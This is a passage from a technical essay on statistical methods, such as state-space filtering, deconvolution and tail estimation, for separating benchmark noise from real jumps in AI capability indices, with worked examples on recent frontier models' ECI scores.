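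The expected average square is slightly below 1 because the analyst has fitted the drift to the same scores. Neither version fails a check. With only 12 innovations, the correlation would be significant only if it were above about 0.57 or below about −0.57, and an average square between about 0.3 and 1.8 would be unremarkable. The checks can therefore reveal a badly wrong model, but they don't show which of these two is better.

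They do identify the least expected score in the series, that of GPT-5 Pro, which came 61 days after GPT-5 and gained only 0.29 points, against the 2.3 predicted by the trend. With q = 0, its standardised innovation is −1.96, and it is the only one of the 12 scores outside its forecast interval. The step to o3, which has the most striking pace in the series, has a standardised innovation of less than 0.8 in both versions.

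Forecasts should ideally be judged on scores that were not used in the fit. All 13 models lie within Epoch AI's 90% band around its trend line, but Epoch used the same models to draw the line. The band is also wide, spanning 8.0 points on 9 June 2026, while a standard prediction interval from the least-squares line would span 4.6. Epoch refits the trend to 500 resampled versions of the index and then adds the scatter around each line. The noise added by resampling probably explains much of the extra width.

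Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, provides an out-of-sample test. It scored 174 on the ECI, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, names it as one of the two models at the top of the index. The table compares its score with forecasts based on the September data. The two filter forecasts include uncertainty in the drift and assume that the new score is as noisy as Claude Fable 5's.

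| Forecast for 9 November 2026 | Central value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with q = 0 | 166.8 | 163.2 to 170.5 |
| Filter with q = 4 | 168.1 | 163.4 to 172.7 |
| Epoch AI's trend | 167.9 | 164.4 to 173.9 |

The score lies above all three intervals, but only just above Epoch's. It is 3.2 standard deviations above the forecast with q = 0 and 2.1 above the one with q = 4, so it is stronger evidence against perfectly steady progress than against moderately irregular progress. However, it comes from a later version of the index, and the two fixed scores add more noise at this level. If that raised the noise standard deviation from 1.95 to about 2.7 points, the score would be 2.5 standard deviations above the first forecast and 1.8 above the second.

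## Telling a real jump from a noisy score

A score far above the forecast can have three causes. It may be a *measurement outlier*, where the evaluation happened to overstate the capability of a model that was on trend. It may be a *level shift*, a one-off gain that later models keep. Or it may be the first sign of a *slope change*, after which capability grows faster than before. These causes lead to very different forecasts, but the newest score alone is not enough to tell them apart.

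### What later scores should show

Suppose a model scores 6 points above the old trend, two months after the last on-trend model. The table shows how far above the old trend later scores should be on average. The slope-change figures are calculated as if faster growth began right after the last on-trend model.

| Months since the last on-trend model | Outlier | Level shift | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
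| 2 | +6 | +6 | +6 |
| 4 | 0 | +6 | +12 |
| 6 | 0 | +6 | +18 |

All three explanations fit the first row perfectly, because the analyst can adjust the size of the error, the shift or the extra growth to match a single score.

The larger the surprise, the fewer later scores are needed to tell a level shift from an outlier. Suppose progress otherwise follows a known, steady trend, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.46 points, the typical error of the 13 ECI scores. One later score is then enough to tell a 6-point shift from an outlier with at most a 5% risk of error either way. A 3-point shift takes three later scores, and a 2-point shift takes six.

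The later scores must also come from comparable models. If a company's largest model scores far above trend and its next release is a smaller, cheaper model, a return to the old trend is little evidence of whether the first score was accurate.

### Dividing a surprise between noise and progress

The standardised innovation measures how unusual a score is but does not identify the cause. In 1992, the econometricians Andrew Harvey and Siem Jan Koopman proposed dividing the smoothed estimate of each disturbance by its standard deviation and examining each result separately. A large value for the measurement error ε suggests an outlier, and a large value for the irregular progress η suggests a level shift. If the model lets drift vary, a large value for the change in drift suggests a slope change.

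For the newest score, this method gives a tie. With innovation v, innovation variance S and gap g, the estimates are

estimated ε = (r/S) × v, with standard deviation r/√S

estimated η = (qg/S) × v, with standard deviation qg/√S

Dividing each estimate by its standard deviation gives v/√S in both cases. With q = 4, Claude Fable 5.2's score in November 2026 was 2.1 standard deviations above the filter's forecast, so both standardised disturbances are 2.1.

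The next score helps distinguish a real jump from noise. In the 6-point example, suppose the noise variance and the variance of irregular progress between releases are both 1, and the analyst knows the earlier level exactly. Before the next score arrives, the standardised disturbances for progress and noise are both 4.2. If the next score is also 6 points above the old trend, the value for progress rises to 4.6 and the value for noise falls to 3.1. If the next score is back on the old trend, progress falls to 3.1 and noise rises to 4.6.

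Even then, a model with normally distributed disturbances treats one very large disturbance as less plausible than two moderate ones, so it divides the surprise between the two causes. In 1987, the statistician Genshiro Kitagawa showed how to run the filter with other distributions. His method stores the whole probability distribution for the level, not just its mean and variance, and updates it by numerical integration after each score. With a heavy-tailed distribution for η, the level usually moves little but can occasionally jump by almost the full surprise.

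The table shows how many of the 6 points at the surprising release count as real progress under each version. "Heavy-tailed" means a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and a variance of 1.

| True change | Noise | After the surprising score | If the next score is back on trend | If the next score is also 6 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Heavy-tailed | Normal | 4.9 | 3.2 | 5.3 |
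| Normal | Heavy-tailed | 1.1 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| Heavy-tailed | Heavy-tailed | 3.0 | 0.6 | 5.4 |

After the first score, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 4.9 points even though every row has the same variances. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about which kind of extreme event is more common. For a 2-point surprise, all four versions would give between 0.9 and 1.1 points, so these assumptions matter only for large surprises.

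The last row has the same initial average as the first, but its probability curve has two peaks, near 0.6 and 5.4 points. Under this model, the surprise was probably either nearly all noise or nearly all progress, and the next score shows which. This version adapts best to both outcomes. The version that allows heavy tails only in true change still estimates a 3.2-point advance, even though the next release's score did not confirm it.

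### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. The company tracks progress with its own variant of Epoch's index, the AECI, which draws on hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model compares the slope of the company's AECI frontier before and after a chosen breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. Moving the breakpoint to Claude Opus 4.6, released 61 days before Mythos Preview, changes the rise to 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of 4.28.

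A single level shift could produce similar ratios. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the earlier line, which rose by 13.6 points a year. If the earlier models lay exactly on that line and the slope never changed, fitting a bent line through the scores would give ratios of about 1.9 and 3.6 for the same two breakpoints. The later breakpoint gives a higher ratio because the fit spreads the same gain over less time. The later ratio is also very sensitive to noise, changing by about 0.4 for each point of error in Mythos Preview's score.

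The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with entirely new sets of benchmarks. For a simple average of independent benchmarks, they would vary only half as much. A later estimate for Mythos Preview has a 95% interval from 156.19 to 162.84, which implies a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The excess of 5.8 points is 3.4 standard deviations, but it would be only 1.7 if the true standard deviation were twice as large.

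Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview and conceded that the new model was weaker, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 point above the earlier trend line. The two models may not be comparable, so this may not mean that Mythos Preview's score was an outlier. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. If that is right, a smaller model could score close to the trend even if the lead is real.

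The lead also remained when the benchmarks changed. In May, Anthropic recalculated the scores with 11 evaluations instead of 25 and put Mythos Preview at 158.3 and Opus 4.7 at 154.1. The 4.2-point gap is close to the 4.5 points implied by the April figures.

A more comparable model followed on 9 June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 scores Mythos 5 at 161.29 and the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.91. The table shows the scores each explanation would have predicted for Mythos 5, calculated from Anthropic's slopes and the 63 days between the models.

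| Explanation for Mythos Preview's score | Predicted score of Mythos 5 | Actual minus predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier of 5.8 points | 155.5 | +5.8 |
| Level shift, old slope | 161.3 | 0.0 |
| Slope of 28.8 points a year | 163.9 | −2.6 |
| Slope of 67.4 points a year | 170.5 | −9.3 |

The level shift predicts the score almost exactly. Anthropic also concludes that the old trend continued from a higher level, and considers the result inconsistent with compounding acceleration. The case against acceleration is convincing for the steepest slope, but the interval for Mythos 5 implies a standard deviation of 2.1 points, so the score predicted by a slope of 28.8 is only 1.3 standard deviations from the actual score. In September, Anthropic still saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

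An error shared by both Mythos models' scores could also look like a level shift. For example, a set of benchmarks that happened to suit this type of model would have raised both scores. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

Outside data suggest a smaller jump. *How good is Mythos?*, a blog post from May 2026, reports that Anthropic's figures put Mythos Preview 5 to 7 months ahead of the company's own trend. Using public benchmark results and Epoch's code, the post estimates an ECI score of 160.35, one month ahead of the trend for all developers (range −1 to 3.7 months). Adding the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro and other tests raises the estimate to 161.5, two months ahead (0.3 to 4.5).

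The choice of comparison line explains most of this difference. The post's simple conversion of Anthropic's own score to the ECI scale gives 161, which is still only 1.6 months ahead of the trend. Mythos Preview was therefore a large jump for Anthropic but a modest one for the industry, which suggests that much of Anthropic's gain was catching up.

Mythos Preview's lead also depends on the date assigned to it. Other models enter the trend when they become generally available, but Mythos Preview enters on the day it was announced. Any later date would reduce its lead, while counting from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff began using an early version, would add 1.4 months.

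### Two estimates of a jump in cyber capability

Estimates of Mythos Preview's cyber capability differ more. The same blog post pools several cyber evaluations and puts the model 0.75 months ahead of trend, with a 90th percentile of 2.6 months. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and finds a lead of 7 months, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. The post's 90th percentile is below the bottom of Epoch's interval, so random error alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

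Part of the difference comes from testing different versions of the model. Some early evaluations, including Microsoft's, used a checkpoint from before the April release. That checkpoint was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the April version was much stronger. As of May, no model had publicly completed the harder of two simulated network attacks run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute later reported that the April version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

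The blog post and Epoch's index also use different benchmarks. The blog post treats CyberGym, where models must reproduce known software flaws, as its strongest evidence against a large jump, because Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch considers CyberGym essentially saturated. Its index includes two newer tests of exploit development, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, where models still had plenty of room to improve. Anthropic's results for two of its own models show how much the choice of benchmark matters.

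| Test | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 73.1% | 83.1% |
| ExploitBench, average capabilities reached out of 16 | 3.66 | 9.90 |
| Firefox, full working exploits | 1.2% | 70.8% |

The pooling method further reduces the post's estimate. It fits a trend to each benchmark on the logit scale and simulates the model's lead many times. In each simulation, it takes the median lead across benchmarks. If a model were 0, 0, 1, 8 and 9 months ahead on five benchmarks, the median would be 1 month and the mean 3.6. A median protects against one faulty benchmark, but it can hide a real jump in a minority of skills.

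Epoch's estimate is better evidence about exploit development because it is based on the released model's results on tests the model had not saturated. The estimate does not establish a similar jump in finding vulnerabilities. Epoch notes that companies using Mythos Preview reported many more flaws, but they also spent much more on the search. In the heavily audited software library curl, the model found only one low-severity flaw.

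### Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra

Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra both scored about 174 in November. These scores were 5.9 to 7.2 points above the forecasts from the September data, a gap equal to five to six months of progress at the trend rate.

When two models from different companies score at the same level, how much the second score adds to the evidence depends on how much error the two scores share. The filter with q = 4 forecast 168.1. If Fable 5.2's noise has a standard deviation of 1.95 points, like Claude Fable 5's, its score raises the estimated level to 171.2. If GPT-6.2 Astra is equally capable and has an independent error of the same size, its score raises the estimate further, to 172.2.

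However, the two models that fix the ECI scale may add a large shared error at this level. With the noise standard deviation of 2.7 points and the correlation of 0.86 from the earlier example, the first score raises the estimate to only 170.3 and the second to 170.4. On these assumptions, the frontier was about two to three and a half months ahead of trend, though the lead could be larger if true change is heavy-tailed. The two scores are also likely to be too high because they were picked as the highest from many releases.

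Lee gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, both released between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. These scores are close to the old trend, which suggests a sudden step rather than gradual acceleration. But they are weak evidence because they may come from a different version of the index.

Later frontier models will provide a better test. For a model released on 9 February 2027, the three explanations predict these scores:

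| Explanation for the November scores | Predicted ECI on 9 February 2027 |
|---|---|
| Outlier, return to the old trend | 171.6 |
| Level shift, then 14 points a year | 177.5 |
| Slope change since Claude Fable 5, 28 points a year | 181.1 |

The level-shift and slope-change predictions differ by only 3.6 points, or 1.3 to 1.8 noise standard deviations, so one new model probably won't distinguish them. By August 2027, they would differ by more than 10 points.

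### Testing for acceleration

Some tests look for a change of slope across the whole series. Ho and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which the pace of progress suddenly doubled. They generated capabilities for hundreds of models, converted them to benchmark scores, and re-estimated capability from those scores. Then they fitted a line with one bend to the frontier models' estimated capabilities and flagged an acceleration when the ratio of the slopes exceeded a threshold.

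At the baseline noise level, the method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months if all models accelerated. Raising the noise from half to four times this baseline made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Noise mattered far more than the size of the acceleration, since the method detected a fourfold or eightfold acceleration only slightly faster than a twofold one.

The method was fast but raised many false alarms. In simulations without acceleration, it raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. Suppose the chance of a real doubling is 10% and the method never misses one. The probability of a real doubling after an alarm is then 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend the method as a prompt for further investigation.

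Accelerations may be even harder to detect in real data than in the simulations. The simulations used normal noise, but when Ho and colleagues ran four tests of normality on the deviations in their real data, three rejected it. Their published formula also adds noise only to models released before the acceleration. If the simulations followed it, detection was easier than it would be in practice.

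Another approach is to compare how well different curves predict later data. Epoch AI's April 2026 study, which found acceleration on three of four measures, compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early data, predicted all the scores in the following six months, then repeated this with one more observation added. It also left out single observations or blocks of data to see whether the best-predicting curve depended on a few data points.

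For the three measures that accelerated, separate lines for models with and without reasoning fit best. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast, so the data contained both a level shift and a slope change. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

This is strong evidence that progress accelerated, but fitting separate lines relies on hindsight. Nobody could have fitted those two lines in spring 2024, before analysts knew which models would use reasoning and that it would matter. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so it is weak evidence against a general speed-up.

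*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* shows that a good fit is weak evidence about the future. Moss fitted four growth curves to METR's data. The curves' scores on a standard measure of how well they predict left-out observations differed by at most about 6 points, too little to choose between them. The table gives the average dates when three of the curves reach two very long 50% time horizons.

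| Growth of ability over time | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |

The fourth curve levels off and almost never reaches either horizon. In Moss's model, linear growth in ability means exponential growth in time horizons, and under the power law and quadratic curves, time horizons grow faster than exponentially. Epoch tested predictions of later releases, which is more relevant to acceleration than predicting left-out observations from the same period, but accurate predictions six months ahead do not show which curve will hold for six years.

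### How a filter can hide a real jump

Cautious settings reduce false alarms but make real jumps harder to see. Suppose capability jumps by 6 points and stays there, and q (here per release) and r both equal 1. After a long series of scores, the gain settles at 0.62. On average, the filter's estimate is then 2.3 points too low after the first score following the jump and less than 1 point too low after the second. If the analyst raises r to 4, the gain falls to 0.39 and the filter needs four scores to come within 1 point. With releases 53 days apart, the average gap in Epoch's current trend, the delay after the jump grows from less than two months to more than five.

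Looking back with a normal smoother doesn't solve this. Even with many scores before and after the jump, a smoother with the correct variances would on average assign only 2.7 of the 6 points to the release where the jump happened. It would spread the rest over neighbouring releases, including earlier ones, making a sudden advance look gradual. With r set to 4, it would assign only 1.5 points to the correct release.

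An analyst can overestimate r by ignoring shared errors or by estimating r from the score series with a normal model. In the second case, the estimate may count a real jump as noise, which makes the jump look unremarkable.

Poor measurements can also hide jumps. One of Anthropic's tests measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic later found that different runs had used different types of processor. By the published values, Mythos Preview's speed-up was 1.4 times that of Claude Opus 4.6. When Anthropic reran the test with the hardware held constant, the ratio was 2.0.

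### Deciding whether to act

The harm from a mistake depends on the decision being made. If an analyst reports a jump that did not happen, forecasts become too aggressive, and a developer may delay a safe model or spend money on unnecessary safeguards. If the analyst dismisses a real jump, a developer may release a model without adequate protection, and others have less time to prepare. A level shift already matters for a model's safeguards, but Anthropic's threshold for automated research concerns a sustained doubling of the pace of progress, so an outlier or a single level shift should not trigger it.

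A practical procedure is:

1. Take all scores from one version of the index, include comparable models that did not set records, and forecast the new score without using it in the fit.
2. Calculate the standardised innovation. Repeat the calculation with half and twice the assumed noise variance, and with correlated errors if the models share benchmarks.
3. If the score remains surprising, test the new model and its predecessor again under the same conditions, then on different benchmarks that neither has saturated. This can take days, while waiting for another comparable release can take months.
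4. Fit normal and heavy-tailed versions of both true change and noise. If they disagree, report the range.
5. Repeat the test for every past release using only the data available at the time. Anthropic did this to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.
6. Before the next release, write down the score that each explanation predicts.
7. Compare the probability of a real jump with a threshold based on the costs of both mistakes.

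If only these two costs matter, the analyst should act when the probability exceeds

cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed jump)

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, this threshold is 50%. If missing a jump is four times as harmful as a false alarm, it is 20%. The 23% probability after an alarm in the example based on Ho and colleagues' simulations would justify acting only under the 20% threshold. The threshold also depends on the response, because a false alarm does little harm if it leads to an additional evaluation but may do a great deal if it leads to a long release delay. An analyst can therefore order new tests immediately and wait for the next comparable model before changing the long-term forecast.

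## Estimating the distribution of true jumps and its tail

Whether a surprising score reflects a real jump depends partly on how often jumps of that size occur. In the earlier example of a 6-point surprise, changing the assumed tails of true change and noise moved the estimated real advance from 1.1 to 4.9 points. An analyst can in principle estimate the distribution of true change from the observed changes and the measured noise, but a dozen changes contain so little information about the tail that its estimate depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

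### Deconvolution

After subtracting drift, an observed change is the irregular part of true change, η, plus the noise in the change, ε(t) − ε(t−1). If f is the density of η and g is the density of that noise, the density of an observed change of size x is

observed density at x = ∫ f(x − u) g(u) du

The integral runs over every possible noise value u and weights each by its probability. The result is a blurred copy of f, and deconvolution is an attempt to undo the blurring.

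The standard method uses *characteristic functions*. For a distribution that is symmetric around zero, the characteristic function φ(ω) is the average of cos(ωx). Small values of ω describe the broad shape of the distribution, and large values describe fine detail. When two independent quantities are added, their characteristic functions multiply, so

φ of true change = φ of observed change / φ of noise

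An inverse Fourier transform then turns the result back into a density.

The noise's characteristic function approaches zero as ω grows, so dividing by it increasingly magnifies any error in the numerator. If each score has normal noise with r = 1, the noise in a change has a characteristic function of exp(−ω²). With n changes, the average of cos(ωx) has a sampling error of about 1/√(2n). The table shows how much the division magnifies that error.

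| ω | Characteristic function of noise | Factor by which division magnifies errors | Changes needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 370 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 55 | 150,000 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 8,100 | 3.3 billion |

With 12 changes, the error at ω = 2 would be about 11, while a characteristic function can never exceed 1. Analysts therefore cut off the calculation at some ω and lose the finer detail.

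Fan (1988) showed in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem* that if the noise is normal and the true density has two bounded derivatives, the smallest achievable error in estimating that density shrinks only in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of observed changes. Halving the error then requires squaring the sample size, for example from 1,000 changes to a million. Estimating the probability of exceeding a fixed threshold is somewhat easier, but halving that error would still require increasing the sample from 1,000 to about 58,000, compared with 4,000 if there were no noise.

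Normal noise is especially harmful because its smoothness wipes out fine detail almost completely. If the noise had a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak, halving the error in the estimated density would take about 23 times as many observations.

Flexible Bayesian methods face the same limit. *Adaptive Posterior Convergence Rates in Bayesian Density Deconvolution with Supersmooth Errors* (2013) describes the logarithmic rate as minimax, meaning no method can converge faster across all densities of the given smoothness. Arellano and Bonhomme (2020) add that the results of Fourier methods tend to depend on where the analyst sets the cutoff, and that the estimated density can be negative in places.

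Doing much better requires assuming more about the true distribution. *Rates of convergence for nonparametric deconvolution* gives the slow rates under normal noise as a reason to consider true densities that are themselves very smooth. Choosing a specific family, such as the Student-t, is a stronger assumption.

### Two measurements of the same change

Deconvolution as described so far requires a known noise distribution. A result published by Kotlarski in 1967 removes this requirement if every change has two independent measurements:

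D₁ = η + U₁

D₂ = η + U₂

The errors U₁ and U₂ must be independent of each other and of η. Whatever the two measurements have in common must then come from η. If everything averages zero, the average of D₁ × D₂ equals q, with no need to know the noise variance. The tail weight follows in a similar way, since

fourth cumulant of η = average of D₁³D₂ − 3 × (average of D₁²) × (average of D₁D₂)

Dividing this by q² gives the excess kurtosis of true change. Kotlarski's lemma extends the idea from these two numbers to the whole distribution. The characteristic function of η satisfies

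log φ(ω) = ∫ i × average of (D₁ e^(iuD₂)) / average of (e^(iuD₂)) du, with u running from 0 to ω

Once φ is known, the distributions of both errors follow by division. According to *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* (2025), the original proof requires characteristic functions that are never zero, which excludes many distributions with a limited range. Evdokimov and White relaxed this condition in 2012.

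Economists often use the lemma because they rarely know the distribution of their measurement errors. But in *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity*, Kato, Sasaki and Ura (2018) point out that for two decades there was no established way to put a confidence band around the estimated density, and they provide one.

For AI models, an evaluator could split a large set of tasks into two halves and calculate every change once on each half. Running the same questions twice is not enough, because both runs share the error from the choice of questions, and the calculation would count that error as true change. Shared error would also be counted as true change if both halves favoured one company's models.

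Selective publication also makes the noise harder to identify. If a developer reports only its two best runs, subtracting one score from the other still cancels capability. But *A Tail-Geometric Approach to Kotlarski's Lemma with Order Statistics* (2026) explains that different error distributions can produce the same distribution of gaps between ranked results, so the gaps alone do not identify the noise. The paper gives further conditions under which ranked measurements can identify the distributions, but publishing every run would avoid the problem.

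### Lasting and temporary changes in earnings

Wages have the same structure as benchmark scores. A promotion raises pay in all later years, while a one-off bonus raises it for only one. Bonhomme and Robin (2006), in *Generalized Nonparametric Deconvolution with an Application to Earnings Dynamics*, modelled the yearly growth of log wages as a lasting shock plus this year's temporary shock minus last year's. Apart from drift, this is the equation for the observed change D(t). The temporary shock corresponds to measurement noise, although some of it is real income.

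Bonhomme and Robin's data covered 659 American men from 1978 to 1987, or about 5,900 yearly changes. Comparing changes over periods of different lengths helps separate lasting shocks from temporary ones, because only the lasting ones accumulate. The variance of wage growth rose from 0.092 over one year to 0.137 over three. They estimated that lasting shocks caused 26% of the variance of yearly growth. Both kinds of shock had heavier tails than a normal distribution, and the temporary shocks appeared to have the heavier tails.

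This affects how to interpret a very large change. When a man's log wage rose by 1.5 in one year (a factor of 4.5), temporary shocks accounted for more than 1.0 of the rise on average in the model. For a rise of the same size over three years, lasting shocks accounted for almost half.

Deconvolution reproduced the middle of the distribution well but not the tails. The table compares the observed yearly changes with those implied by two estimates of the shocks.

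| Source | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Observed wage growth | 0.092 | 21.2 |
| Deconvolution | 0.058 | 3.5 |
| Mixture of two normal distributions for each shock | 0.101 | 8.5 |

The mixture assumes that most shocks come from a narrow normal distribution and the rest from a wide one. It fitted the variance and the tails better than deconvolution, despite being far less flexible. If deconvolution underestimates the tails this badly with 5,900 changes, it can't be expected to estimate them well from the 12 changes in Epoch AI's current trend.

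### Correcting the variance and kurtosis

An analyst who needs only the variance and tail weight of true change can skip the full distribution and solve the earlier moment formulas for q and κη. Writing v for the variance of the observed changes and κD for their excess kurtosis,

q = v − 2r

κη = (v²κD − 2r²κε) / q²

With ample data, this works. Suppose the irregular part of true change has a standard deviation of 1 point in 95% of releases and 5 points in the other 5%. Its variance is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 25 = 2.2, and its excess kurtosis is 17. With normal noise and r = 1, the observed changes have a variance of 4.2 and an excess kurtosis of 4.65. The correction gives

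q = 4.2 − 2 = 2.2

κη = 4.65 × 4.2² / 2.2² = 17

With 100,000 independent changes, the standard error of κη would be about 0.7.

Both the variance and the fourth moment need correcting for noise. Figueroa-López and Lee simulated a year of share prices 1,000 times with a true tail parameter of 0.3. Their estimates averaged about 0.58 when they corrected only the variance and 0.30 when they corrected both. Even with both corrections, individual estimates had a standard deviation of 0.10 with prices every five minutes and 0.07 with prices every second.

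The 12 changes between Epoch AI's record-setting models give a very different result. After subtracting a drift of 14 points a year, their variance is 2.32 and their excess kurtosis is −1.54. The next table applies the correction for three noise levels, assuming normal noise. The published intervals imply an average noise variance of 4.10 per change. Half of that is a realistic alternative because neighbouring models share errors. In the table, q is the variance per change, not per year.

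| Noise assumed | Noise variance in a change | q | κη |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.32 | −1.5 |
| Half the published value | 2.05 | 0.27 | −111 |
| As published | 4.10 | −1.78 | −2.6 |

A variance cannot be negative, and excess kurtosis cannot be below −2, so the correction gives impossible values in both rows with noise. The −111 comes from dividing by q², which is tiny when q is close to zero, so an ordinary sampling error becomes very large.

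The sampling error is also large even before the correction. For data close to normal, the standard error of excess kurtosis is roughly √(24/n), or 1.4 for 12 changes. In the example with q = 2.2, the correction multiplies this by 4.2²/2.2², raising it to 5.2. For heavy-tailed data, even 5.2 is far too low. The large-sample formula that gives a standard error of 0.7 for 100,000 changes gives 61 for 12.

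A small sample also limits how large the sample kurtosis can be. Figueroa-López and Lee's derivation implies that the average fourth power divided by the squared variance cannot exceed the number of changes. With 12 changes measured from a known trend, excess kurtosis cannot exceed 9, even if one change is huge and the rest are zero. The estimate could never reach the true value of 17, however precise the scores. If 5% of releases are potential jumps, 54% of series with 12 changes contain none.

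### Real jumps and errors in the far tail

The variance and kurtosis summarise the whole distribution, but a forecaster may care only about very large jumps. Noise affects very large jumps less than moderate ones if true change has a heavier tail than the noise. The table uses the earlier example of Student-t true change and normal noise, with q = r = 1.

| Threshold | How many times as common observed changes above it are as true ones |
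|---|---|
| +4 points | 6.3 |
| +10 points | 1.4 |
| +20 points | 1.1 |

Normal noise almost never reaches 10 points, so an observed change of that size must be mostly true change. The far tail of the observed changes therefore has nearly the same shape as the tail of the true changes.

If the noise has the heavier tail, extreme observed changes are mostly errors. Suppose true change is normal and each score's error has the Student-t distribution, all with variances of 1. Observed changes above +10 would occur about once in 15,000 releases, and almost all of them would be errors. If true change and both errors had the same Student-t distribution, about one in three extreme upward changes would be real. We could not tell which ones were real from any amount of data on the size of the changes, but we could by repeating the evaluations.

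The *Hill estimator* is a common way to estimate a heavy tail. It divides each of the k largest changes by the (k+1)th largest and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result estimates the *tail index*, which is 0.2 for a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom and higher for heavier tails. Its standard error is roughly the tail index divided by √k. Using the three largest of 12 changes, the standard error would be about 58% of the estimate, even without measurement noise.

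Pere and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Approximation Errors on Extreme Quantile Estimation*, studied how errors in the input values affect the estimator. According to the summary in *Shape without scale* (2026), the Hill estimator keeps its usual large-sample behaviour for heavy-tailed data if the errors are negligible compared with the extreme values and shrink fast enough as k grows.

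This second requirement matters because a larger sample also contains more extreme errors. Morozov (2022), in *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity*, derives conditions under which the largest of many noisy estimates behaves like the largest true value. These conditions are easier to meet when the noise has lighter tails or the true values have heavier ones. With normal noise, the number of units can grow almost exponentially with the amount of data per unit. With other noise, every increase in the number of units may require more precise measurements. If the conditions fail, the noisy maximum is misleading under at least one possible relationship between the errors and the true values. Adding many poorly evaluated AI model releases may therefore not improve an estimate of the tail.

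Noise inflates counts above a moderate threshold because more true values lie just below it than just above it. *Extreme Value Inference with Measurement Error* (Yue, Martinez Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in a study of earthquakes caused by gas extraction at Groningen in the Netherlands. Extreme-value analysts usually fit a *generalised Pareto distribution*, which has one parameter for the tail's scale and another for its shape, to the values above a threshold. Yue and colleagues also modelled the values below the threshold, because errors can push some of them over it. They then convolved the whole distribution with normal noise and fitted the result to the observed magnitudes.

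They tested the method on 200 simulated datasets of 2,000 earthquakes each, with a true tail scale of 0.6. When they ignored the noise, the estimated scale was too large and the estimated shape too low, and both biases grew with the noise. The table shows how much of the extra error from noise the correction removed.

| Standard deviation of noise | Extra error removed, shape | Extra error removed, scale |
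|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11% | 30% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 51% |

At a noise level of 0.1, the correction did not reliably help, because the uncertainty added by estimating the noise roughly offset the reduction in bias. So even with 2,000 observations and the right model, most of the error that noise caused in the estimated shape remained.

### A procedure for short series

With only a dozen changes, the analyst has to choose a family of distributions for true change and show how much the choice matters. Maneesoonthorn and colleagues provide some support for fitting such a model together with the noise. When they estimated how often share prices jump, allowing for error in the measured jumps made the results more accurate. For AI capability, the steps are:

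1. Define the event, for example at least one release in the next year that advances 6 ECI points more than the trend predicts.
2. Subtract the expected drift from each change, and attach the measured noise variances and correlations.
3. Choose at least two families for true change. A normal distribution makes large jumps extremely rare. A Student-t distribution allows jumps of all sizes, but the analyst has to fix its degrees of freedom or give them a strong prior. A mixture has a stated probability that a release is a potential jump, and a wider distribution for those releases.
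4. State the priors, and calculate the probability of the event that they imply before using the data.
5. Fit the distribution of true change and the noise together, allowing for uncertainty in every parameter.
6. For each posterior draw, simulate a year of releases. The share of simulated years that contain the event is the estimate.
7. Repeat the calculation with less noise, more noise and different priors, and report all the results.

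The calculation should use true changes rather than simulated scores, because the question is how often capability itself jumps. It should also average over the uncertainty in q. A normal distribution with q = 2.2 gives only a 0.02% chance of a 6-point jump in a year with seven releases. With q = 6, the chance is about 5%, so even a small probability that q is this large can account for most of the average.

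The choice of distribution family matters just as much when the analyst knows q exactly. With the same variance of 2.2, a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom gives a chance of 1.2%, and the mixture used earlier gives 4.0%.

### Naive and corrected answers on a simulated series

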